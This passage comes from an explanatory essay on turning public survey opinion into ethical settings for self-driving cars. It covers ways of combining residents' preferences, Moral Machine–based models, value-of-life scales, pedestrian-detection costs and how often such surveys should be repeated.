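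| Dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 83% | 13% |

A minority therefore loses most on the questions where it differs most from the majority. Feffer and colleagues also consider what happens when the groups misreport their weights to get their way. If the groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Strangers picked at random for a survey would struggle to coordinate their answers, but a large motoring club could advise its members what to say.

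One could instead pick a respondent at random for each dilemma and follow that person's weights. A minority would then decide its share of dilemmas on average, and nobody would have a reason to lie. But about one dilemma in ten would go to somebody who thinks a lawful pedestrian is worth twenty others, and two cars in the same pile-up might follow different people. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses Moral Machine data to test voting rules that aim to treat groups proportionally over a series of decisions. That may be fairer to groups than averaging, but it doesn't help a person who is hit because it was another group's turn to decide.

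Majority votes can also contradict one another. Suppose a car must harm either its passenger, an adult on the pavement or a child who has run into the road, and three residents rank these outcomes.

| Resident | Least bad | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Passenger | Adult | Child |
| Ben | Adult | Child | Passenger |
| Carla | Child | Passenger | Adult |

Ana and Carla would rather the car hit the passenger than the adult. Ana and Ben would rather it hit the adult than the child, and Ben and Carla would rather it hit the child than the passenger. Whoever the car hits, two of Ana, Ben and Carla would rather it had hit someone else.

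Medians can fail in a similar way when features combine. Suppose one resident thinks a child counts for 3 adults and ignores the signal. Another ignores age and thinks a lawful pedestrian counts for 3 unlawful ones, and a third ignores both. The median weight is 1 for both age and the signal, so the car would spare two adults crossing on red over one child crossing on green. Yet two of the three residents think a child on green counts for 3 adults on red. Dietrich and List give an example with forecasts of productivity, employment and GDP, in which the means are inconsistent too. Means are sure to be consistent only when the weights are added instead of multiplied, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

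| Rule | Influence of minorities | Exaggerated answers | Consistency across cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the weights | Some, but less than their share | Very sensitive | Consistent if weights add up |
| Median of each weight | Only by which side of the middle they are on | Resistant | Can fail when features combine |
| Majority vote on each dilemma | None, unless others are split or indifferent | Resistant | Can go round in a circle |
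| Random respondent | Exactly their share | Resistant | Varies with the person picked |

Dietrich and List conclude that the median, though imperfect, performs reasonably well overall. That seems right for a single trade-off such as the traffic signal. For a long list of weights, a region could start from the mean, cap extreme answers, and test the resulting setting by using models of the individual respondents to predict how they would vote on thousands of invented dilemmas. If a vote went 90 to 10 against the setting's choice, the region would know that averaging had gone wrong there.

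### A summary of 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built individual models of this kind for 1,303,778 Moral Machine players. They described each outcome by 23 numbers: how many of each of the 20 characters it involved, how many in total, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. For each player, the software looked for the list of weights β that made her choices most probable. The probability that she prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

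P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where β·x is the weighted sum for *x*, and Φ(d) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%.

A car can't run 1.3 million models in a split second, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged them into one summary model in advance. In a dilemma, the car chooses the option that scores highest in this model. They intended the method only for dilemmas that neither engineering nor the law can resolve.

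They then proved that it hardly matters which voting rule the system uses. The option with the highest score is a winner under every rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. These rules include plurality, in which the option with the most first choices wins, and the Borda count, in which voters give each option points according to its rank. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the theory by proving that many voting rules are efficient in this setting, whereas only a few are in ordinary elections.

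The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the votes come from the summary model, not from the players. In the traffic-signal example, suppose every player gives an unlawful pedestrian a weight of 1 and a lawful one a weight of 1, 2 or 20. If the individual models voted on one lawful pedestrian against three unlawful ones, about 16% of the votes would go to the lawful one. In the summary model her weight is 3.2, and she gets Φ(0.2), or 58%, of the votes. Any of these voting rules would then favor her, but only because of the averaging.

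Such cases seem to be uncommon in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary chose the same option as a Borda count over the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. But the roughly 2% of two-option dilemmas where they differed may well include those in which a minority felt strongly. The test also doesn't show that the individual models were right. Players answered about 14 dilemmas each, which is too few to determine 23 weights. In simulations with 20 weights and known preferences, the fitted models picked the right winner only 74.6% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 88.2% with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out over many voters, but a mistake that most players share, such as misreading a picture, wouldn't.

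Averaging also gives more influence to someone who settles every dilemma by one clear rule than to someone who hesitates, because the weights in this model grow with the consistency of a player's answers. Rescaling each player's weights to the same overall size first, as Feffer and colleagues do in their analysis, would prevent this. A region would have to decide whether to rescale, since hesitation might be a sign of careful thought.

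### Borrowing answers from the rest of the group

The hierarchical model in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* works better with short questionnaires because it uses the whole group's answers to estimate each person's weights, on the assumption that weights follow a bell curve across the group. It also describes 24 characters and circumstances with 18 features. An elderly man, for example, counts as male, old and human, so the model can also learn the weight for "old" from dilemmas about elderly women.

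To test the model, the researchers fitted it to eight of each player's first 13 answers and predicted the other five, using 10,000 players. They treated samples of 4 to 128 players as groups. Predictions improved as the group grew, and the model did better than versions that ignored individual differences or treated each player in isolation. A sample of 1,727 American players took longer over dilemmas for which the model predicted a close call, which suggests that it captured something about how they decide.

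The model estimates what individuals and groups value, but it doesn't produce a setting. The paper leaves open how to combine those values into one, and suggests the method of Noothigattu and colleagues for that step. Using the group's average would bring back the problem with the mean, and the bell curve can make that problem harder to see. A curve with the same mean and spread as the traffic-signal answers would put 51% of people above 3, although only 10% gave an answer that high. It would also give 28% of people a negative number, which would mean they wanted cars to aim at lawful pedestrians.

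Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, simulated populations whose weights didn't follow a bell curve. A neural network that made no assumption about the distribution predicted their choices better than a hierarchical model that assumed one. But the network doesn't produce a list of weights that a legislature could inspect, and giving it eight answers from a particular person didn't noticeably improve its predictions about her. A simpler precaution is to plot the answers before choosing a curve.

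### Value-of-life scales

Once a region has combined its residents' preferences, engineers need to put them in a form that software can use. The simplest is a single scale that gives a value to everything a car might hit. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, fitted such scales to the choices of 101 people, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference. Each drove a virtual car and had either one or four seconds to choose between two lanes. The lanes held objects, animals, people or groups, and sometimes one lane was empty.

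The researchers used logistic regression, which converts the difference between two values into a probability in the same way as the Bradley–Terry model. They compared three versions, each also accounting for a habit of staying in the starting lane and a preference for left or right.

| Model | Numbers to estimate | Correct predictions, 4 seconds | Correct predictions, 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
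| A separate number for each pair of obstacles | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value for each obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value for each category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

A single scale with five categories (empty lanes, objects, animals, individual people and groups) was enough to predict most choices. A standard measure that penalises needless complexity favoured this version. It gives every individual person the same value, so a region that forbade cars to rank people would lose almost no accuracy by using it.

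The 91% is less impressive than it looks because many of the pairs were easy. Nearly everyone, for example, would rather hit a goat than a child. Choices between two people were rarer, and the scale could get them wrong. It predicted that drivers would hit a woman slightly more often than a man, but when they had four seconds to decide, they hit the man in four of the five direct comparisons.

The values are also not weights like those in the harm score, because only the differences between them matter. A boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12, and the difference of 0.64 means a 65% chance that a driver saves the boy. Subtracting 2 from every value leaves all such predictions unchanged, but it reverses the result when the values of two men are added and compared with the boy's. The men lead 4.24 to 2.76 before the subtraction, and the boy leads 0.76 to 0.24 after it.

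Engineers need a true zero before they add such values or multiply them by risks. The empty lane would be a poor zero because drivers hit an obstacle instead of taking it in only 2.8% of cases, presumably by mistake. The distance from zero would mostly measure how often people press the wrong key. Survey questions with stated risks avoid this problem.

### Ethical valence theory

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes using ranks instead. In its ethical valence theory, every road user has a claim not to be harmed by the car, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Everyone also has a valence, a rank for how acceptable society finds it to protect that kind of person. In the paper's example, young pedestrians rank highest and adult vehicle passengers lowest. A moral profile then determines how the car balances its own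 passengers against everyone else.

The car calculates harm as *c* × Δv. As in the risk-based planner, Δv is the change in a person's velocity, and *c* rises with the probability of serious injury. Because its steering is imprecise, the car then multiplies each possible harm by the probability that it occurs. In the worked example, a car that aims at a wall still has a 10% chance of hitting a young pedestrian. That crash would cause a harm of 15.7, so the pedestrian's expected harm is 1.57.

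The car in the example can hit the wall, the pedestrian or an oncoming vehicle. Its choice depends on the profile and the speed.

| Moral profile | At 54 km/h | At 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism: protect the highest-ranked person unless the car's passengers face severe injury | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism: protect the car's passengers unless a higher-ranked person faces severe injury | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

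At 54 km/h the "altruistic" car hits the pedestrian, because every option exceeds the car's limit for severe injury and it switches to protecting its passengers. Evans and colleagues set that limit at a change in velocity of 28 km/h for a frontal crash. Near the limit, an error of 1 km/h in the car's estimate may lead it to hit someone its own settings were meant to spare. Their calculation assumes that the car observes everyone's position perfectly.

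Ranking also loses much of the information in a survey. Children would rank above adults whether 55% or 95% of residents wanted to protect them more. German law forbids the ranks by age in the example. The European ban on putting occupants first appears to rule out threshold egoism. Evans and colleagues recognise that rules like Germany's might leave only broad types of road user to rank, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The system would still be usable, but residents' moral beliefs would play a small part in it.

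### Choosing what goes into a goal function

Adding up weighted considerations avoids some of these sudden switches. An ethical goal function gives each state of the world *x* a score:

U(x) = w₁u₁(A₁(x)) + w₂u₂(A₂(x)) + …

Each A is an attribute, such as physical harm or delay, *u* expresses how good or bad a given amount of it is, and *w* is its weight. Someone has to choose the attributes before estimating the weights. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) at Utrecht University and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, developed a method for choosing attributes in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*.

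The researchers started from medical ethics, which has its own dilemmas about scarce treatment. They recruited 100 people on campus, all aged 18 to 34, to read traffic scenarios and rate how relevant each attribute was from 1 to 5. Half the scenarios were matters of life and death, and the rest were ordinary driving.

| Attribute | Life and death | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
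| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Whether the car obeys the law | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Participants could also propose attributes, and the researchers added environmental harm and energy efficiency as a result. About half the participants thought the original list was incomplete. A survey with a fixed list of attributes, like the Moral Machine, wouldn't have revealed these gaps.

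A region can use the scores to choose its questions, but it can't use them as weights. Ratings of 4.61 for physical harm and 1.99 for arrival time don't establish how many minutes of delay are as bad as a broken leg. Attributes can also overlap. People may want to protect a child because she is vulnerable, because her death would devastate her family, or because she has had less of her life, and these are separate attributes on the list. If all three raised her score, the car would count her age three times, and a legal filter that deleted only one would leave the other two in place.

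Gros and colleagues infer that the weights may have to change in critical situations. If they changed abruptly, engineers would again need a threshold, and a small measurement error could again reverse a decision. Changing the weights gradually with the level of danger would reduce that risk.

### Public opinion about what the car sees

Every setting depends on the car recognising who is in front of it. Its software typically estimates the probability that each part of a camera image shows a road, a person or something else, and the usual rule is to pick the most probable label. If a patch is 51% likely to be road and 49% likely to be a person, the software labels it road. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, point out that this rule treats every mistake as equally bad, an ethical choice engineers may not know they are making.

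The alternative is to pick the label with the lowest expected cost:

cost of label k = c(k, 1)p(1) + c(k, 2)p(2) + …

Here p(y) is the probability that the patch shows *y*, and c(k, y) is the penalty for labelling it *k* when it shows *y*. If the penalty for overlooking a person is ten times the penalty for detecting one who isn't there, the software labels the patch a person whenever the probability that it shows one is above 1 in 11, about 9%.

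Chan and colleagues asked the public in an online survey how serious various mistakes would be. The 520 respondents gave 5,045 ratings, on a scale from 1 to a million times as bad as mistaking a car for a bus. Some answered as passengers and others as people outside the car. The researchers put the average ratings into image-recognition software and counted the people it missed in street scenes from European cities.

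| Source of the costs | Overlooked within 46.5 metres | Overlooked within 20.6 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 745 | 90 |
| Respondents answering as passengers | 534 | 77 |
| Respondents answering as people outside | 607 | 82 |
| Men | 550 | 79 |
| Women | 599 | 81 |

The distances are the researchers' assumed braking distances for a car travelling at 50 and 30 km/h. With every group's costs, the software missed fewer people than with the usual rule, but it also falsely detected more. With the passengers' costs, the share of the area labelled "human" that showed a human fell from 88.2% to 85.0%, which could mean more needless braking.

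Respondents who answered as people outside the car rated overlooking a person as more serious than those who answered as passengers did, and women rated it as more serious than men did. Yet both groups' ratings made the software overlook more people, because they also rated the opposite mistake as more serious, and only the ratios between ratings affect what the software does. Respondents found the survey challenging on average, and presumably none of them could have foreseen this effect. A government that uses such a survey should show people what their answers would make the car do and let them revise those answers.

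Chan and colleagues don't recommend installing their costs in cars. They tested only one camera system, and real cars may also use radar and lidar. But costs of this kind affect every second of driving, and setting them doesn't require anyone to rank lives. Public opinion may be better used to set these costs than to set weights for dilemmas.

### From survey pictures to real streets

The software in that study put everyone into one class, "human". A car with only this class can't apply a weight for age, even if the residents want one. Even much better software would have trouble with other features in the surveys.

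| Feature in a survey | What a car could probably detect |
|---|---|
| Number of people | Usually, but not in a dense crowd or inside another vehicle |
| Child or adult | Often, from height and movement |
| Crossing on green or red | Only if it knows what the pedestrian signal shows |
| Sex | A guess from build and clothing |
| Profession, criminal record or family | Almost never |

Participants in the study by Gros and colleagues thought a father's death would cause more psychological harm than the death of a man without a family, but a camera cannot tell which man is a father. One of the scenarios even specified that a cashier and a lawyer looked similar.

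Detection errors also change what a weight should be. Suppose a tenth of pedestrians are children, and the software recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for children. Of every 1,000 pedestrians, it labels 90 children and 45 adults as children, so only two-thirds of the people it labels as children are children. If residents want an extra weight of 3 for a child, the software should add only 2 for someone it has labelled as one. This can change what the car does. Suppose someone labelled as a child has run into the road, where a person's weight is 8, and the car can avoid them only by hitting someone labelled as an adult on the pavement, where the weight is 10. If the software treats its labels as certain, it compares 11 with 10 and the car swerves. With the correction for errors, the car brakes in its lane, because the software compares 10 with slightly more than 10, as the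 person on the pavement might be a child.

A car in real traffic also has more than two options. The system by Noothigattu and colleagues handles this better than a simple vote, because removing an option the car wouldn't have taken never changes its choice. Suppose 60% of residents want the car to swerve and 40% want it to stay in its lane. Swerving wins a simple vote, but if the planner lists two almost identical swerves and each gets 30%, staying wins. This would happen often with a planner that generates hundreds of similar trajectories.

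The fall from 98.2% to 95.1% as the options rise from two to ten is therefore fairly small, but it measures only the averaging step. The test dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that its data include neither probabilities nor degrees of harm. A real swerve might slightly endanger a cyclist, give the passenger whiplash and halve a child's risk of dying, and the players' answers give no basis for weighing these effects against each other.

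A region could measure the whole loss before any car used its setting. Researchers would take recorded traffic, add emergencies in simulation and run the car's own detection software on the scenes. They would compare the car's choices with those of a new sample of residents who had seen the same scenes and been told the risks. Scenes on which residents are divided need a separate score, since a 95% match means little if most of the choices are easy, such as between a person and a goat. The researchers should also score a car that always brakes in its lane. If it matches the residents' choices nearly as well, the region may not need the weights.

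## How often the survey should be repeated

Even a setting that matched residents' choices well at first would probably go out of date. Pölzler, whose relativistic car has to follow its society's current beliefs, wants researchers to repeat their surveys at short intervals, though he doesn't say how short. He thinks beliefs are most likely to change while the cars are new. Bergmann and colleagues also expect that using the cars will change people's intuitions.

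Other technologies have had this effect. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, point out that the contraceptive pill changed norms about premarital sex. Machines that keep a brain-dead patient's heart and lungs working changed how doctors and patients think about the ethics of ending life. Rahwan and his co-authors, who helped create the Moral Machine, describe their surveys as experiments on a technology that people could only imagine. They add that people are often bad at predicting their own feelings, even about situations they know well.

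Bishop found in 2026 that only 5% of Americans had ridden in a self-driving car, so most respondents still have to imagine what it is like. Opinion could change as more people ride in the cars, even if nobody heard a new argument. As a hypothetical example, if riding in one made people 10 percentage points more likely to accept a particular setting, and the share who had ridden rose from 5% to 45% in four years, national support would rise by 4 points, or one point a year.

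### How often people contradict themselves

People also change their answers when nothing around them has changed. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked Americans which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

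Research on trolley problems gives similar results. According to Boerstler and colleagues, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found that 8–20% of participants changed sides on whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others.

| Study | Time covered | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, sacrificial dilemmas | About a week between answers | 8–20% of participants |
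| Boerstler and colleagues, controversial kidney choices | Two weeks | 10–18% of answers |
| Boerstler and colleagues, clear kidney choices | Two weeks | 1% of answers or fewer |
| Keswani and colleagues, easy and hard kidney choices | Up to two weeks | 6–20% of answers |

The kidney studies count answers that differ from a participant's usual one, so their figures understate how often two sessions conflict. Someone who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time will give conflicting answers in two sessions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Some people never change their answers, so the average for a group is lower, roughly 20% for the controversial choices.

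Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. Participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues took longer over their unusual answers, 11 to 14 seconds on average compared with 9 or 10 for the others. They wavered most when the two patients seemed to have almost equal claims. These close choices are also the most useful for estimating weights, because an easy choice shows little about how much one feature counts against another.

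Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions of two models of the same person matched on about 80% of choices, and those of models of two different people matched on 73%. When the researchers replaced the real answers with those of an imaginary participant who followed one rule perfectly, the predictions still matched only 89% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to 60 answers. The small gap between 80% and 73% therefore doesn't show that people agree with themselves hardly more than with strangers.

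Some changes in people's answers may be improvements. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A government would want to ignore the tired answers and use the considered ones, but it couldn't distinguish them by looking only at the choices. Researchers would have to ask people why they had changed their answers.

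Nobody appears to have put the same driving dilemmas to the same people twice, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that the results for self-driving cars might be very different. Trolley problems are the closest substitute. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* found that answers to trolley problems were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality. People are therefore unlikely to be much more consistent about hard choices between pedestrians.

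### Telling a change in society from noise

Most individual inconsistency cancels out in a large sample. Imagine asking 1,000 people twice, a year apart, whether cars should favour pedestrians who cross lawfully. If 120 change from yes to no and 100 from no to yes, 22% have changed their answer, but support has fallen by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. If 160 had changed to no and 60 to yes, the same number would have changed their answer, but support would have fallen by 10 points, far more than chance could plausibly explain.

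Wavering makes real changes in opinion look smaller. If everyone gives the opposite of their settled view 15% of the time, a rise in support from 50% to 60% shows up as a rise from 50% to 57%. The survey would understate any change in support by 30%.

Opinion can also shift between generations while individuals stay the same. In *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018) asked the same people to judge several moral dilemmas twice, eight years apart, and found no overall change. But a recent sample was more willing to sacrifice one person for the good of others than an earlier sample of the same age. A government that kept questioning the same people would have missed this difference.

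Public opinion changes slowly as younger generations replace older ones. If 1.5% of a country's adults die each year, the same number of young people come of age, and support for a setting is 20 percentage points higher among the new adults than among those who died, national support rises by 0.3 points a year.

### What a survey can detect

For two separate random samples of *n* people each, with opinion near 50%, the smallest statistically significant difference is

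1.96 × √(0.5 / n)

A difference between two surveys must reach 4.4 percentage points to be statistically significant if each survey has 1,000 people, and 1.4 points if each has 10,000. If opinion drifts by one point a year, that takes more than four years with the smaller surveys and about a year and a half with the larger ones.

These times are optimistic. When the real change is exactly 4.4 points, chance will make the measured change smaller than that about half the time. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a change, which requires a difference about 1.4 times as large. The last column of the table also allows for wavering that hides 30% of the drift.

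| People per survey | Smallest significant difference | Difference with an 80% chance of detection | Years needed at one point a year, with wavering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 8.9 |
| 4,000 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points | 2.8 |

The middle row matches the precision expected of the national survey specified earlier. Even if there were no wavering, a government would need to survey about 39,000 people every year to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change within a year.

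### How fast values have moved

The World Values Survey began in 1981 and aims for a new wave about every five years. The share of British respondents who considered homosexuality justifiable rose from about 12% in 1981 to about 66% in 2022, or 1.3 points a year. Few moral attitudes have changed so much. If opinion about self-driving cars changed as fast, it would shift by 6 or 7 points between waves, which is large enough to detect with a sample of 4,000.

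The European Social Survey has interviewed new samples every two years since 2002. It requires each country, except the smallest, to achieve the precision of a simple random sample of 1,500 people. At that precision, a difference between two successive rounds has to reach 3.6 percentage points to be statistically significant. Most opinions move less than that in two years, so researchers usually have to compare several rounds to detect a change.

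More rounds add little precision. Over ten years, six samples of 1,500 could detect a steady drift as small as 0.30 points a year, while the first and last alone could detect one of 0.36. The four rounds in between are useful mainly for showing when opinion moved. A government might learn, for instance, that support for a setting had been stable until the cars arrived in a new city.

Both surveys repeat many questions word for word, and a survey about cars should do the same. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies in which the way the researchers asked could reverse which of two actions seemed morally better. If one survey asked people to choose between two crashes and the next asked them to rate each crash separately, the government could mistake a change in method for a change in values. When researchers have to change a question, they can give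 the old and new versions to random halves of the same sample and measure the difference.

### Fixed dates, events and panels

A government could survey residents on fixed dates, survey them after an event such as a notorious crash, or question the same panel of people repeatedly.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New sample at fixed dates | Nobody can choose a convenient moment | Can miss a sudden change for years |
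| Survey after an event | Quickly covers a question nobody had foreseen | May measure shock rather than settled opinion |
| Same panel every time | Detects smaller changes and shows who changed | Misses new adults and loses members |
| Rolling panel, with a third replaced each time | Includes new adults and keeps some of the precision | Harder to run and analyse |

A panel measures change more precisely than new samples do because it compares the same people's answers over time. If 20% of members change their answer between two surveys, a panel of 4,000 can detect a shift of 1.4 points, which would otherwise require two new samples of 10,000 each. The advantage shrinks over longer periods, as more people change their minds. It is also difficult to keep members. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions,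 though the study took about two weeks. Those who stay may become unlike other residents because they have thought about so many crash scenarios.

Surveys taken soon after an event such as a crash are the riskiest basis for changing a setting. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, which didn't require a survey because the state was responding to a safety problem. If a pollster had asked Californians the week of the crash how much protection cars should give pedestrians, their answers might have been quite different from the ones they would have given six months later.

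Researchers need at least three measurements to find out whether such an effect lasts. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, which tested how chatbots programmed with a moral outlook influence people. Its 124 participants first judged dilemmas on their own. A week later, some of them discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot, and two weeks after that, all the participants judged the dilemmas alone again. To study the effect of a crash, researchers could use the last regular survey as the first measurement and take the others one week and six months after the crash.

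### When a new result should change the cars

A government should probably survey opinion more often than it changes the setting. Each change costs money, because manufacturers have to test the new software and, under UN rules on updates, assess whether it affects the vehicle's approval. Each change also makes the cars less predictable. While an update spreads through a fleet, two cars of the same model may respond differently to the same pedestrian, who can't tell which version either is running. Frequent changes would also give people more chances to manipulate the setting, as Pölzler fears.

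Frequent surveys also produce more false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a preference that hasn't changed still has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing to change between two surveys. If a government tracked the nine preferences in the Moral Machine by comparing each survey with the one before, and none of them changed, ten annual comparisons would produce four or five false alarms on average, while two comparisons five years apart would produce about one.

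A simple majority rule would make this worse. In one of Bigman and Gray's American samples, 53% wanted cars to favour people who obey the law. If opinion were evenly split, about half of all surveys would show a majority by chance, and the setting might change every few years even though opinion had not. The law could instead introduce a weight for lawful crossing only when support reached 55%, and remove it only when support fell below 45%. With a sample of 4,000, a survey of an evenly split population would almost never pass either limit by chance.

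Before updating the cars, the government could also require that a second survey, at least six months later, confirm the change, and that the new weights alter what the car does in a noticeable share of simulated emergencies. In the earlier example of the boy crossing on red, the car would still spare him if the extra weight for a child fell from 3 to 2.5, so updating thousands of cars would change nothing in that case.

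Rahwan and colleagues discuss the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can shape a technology most easily when they know least about its effects. One response is to keep regulation flexible enough to adapt as people learn more. A law on ethical settings could therefore fix the survey dates and the conditions for changing the weights, but leave the weights themselves to a regulation that ministers can amend with parliament's consent.

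### A possible schedule

None of these researchers proposes an interval in years, so any schedule has to be inferred from how fast opinion might change and how small a change a survey could detect. While self-driving cars are still spreading, a survey every two or three years seems reasonable. With a sample of 4,000 and no allowance for wavering, surveys two years apart have an 80% chance of detecting a drift of about 1.6 points a year, which is somewhat faster than the change in British attitudes to homosexuality. Surveys three years apart have the same chance of detecting a drift of about one point a year. Annual surveys of that size would reliably detect only changes of more than 3 points a year.

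Once two surveys in a row had found no important change, the government could switch to a survey every five years. Surveys that far apart could detect a drift of about 0.6 points a year. Generational change of 0.3 points a year would take about ten years to detect, but a change that slow would leave the setting only slightly out of date in the meantime.

The first survey could also help improve the schedule. Researchers could give 500 of its respondents the same driving dilemmas again two weeks later, to measure how often people change their answers. If they did so much less often than participants in the kidney studies did, later surveys could detect the same amount of drift with fewer interviews.
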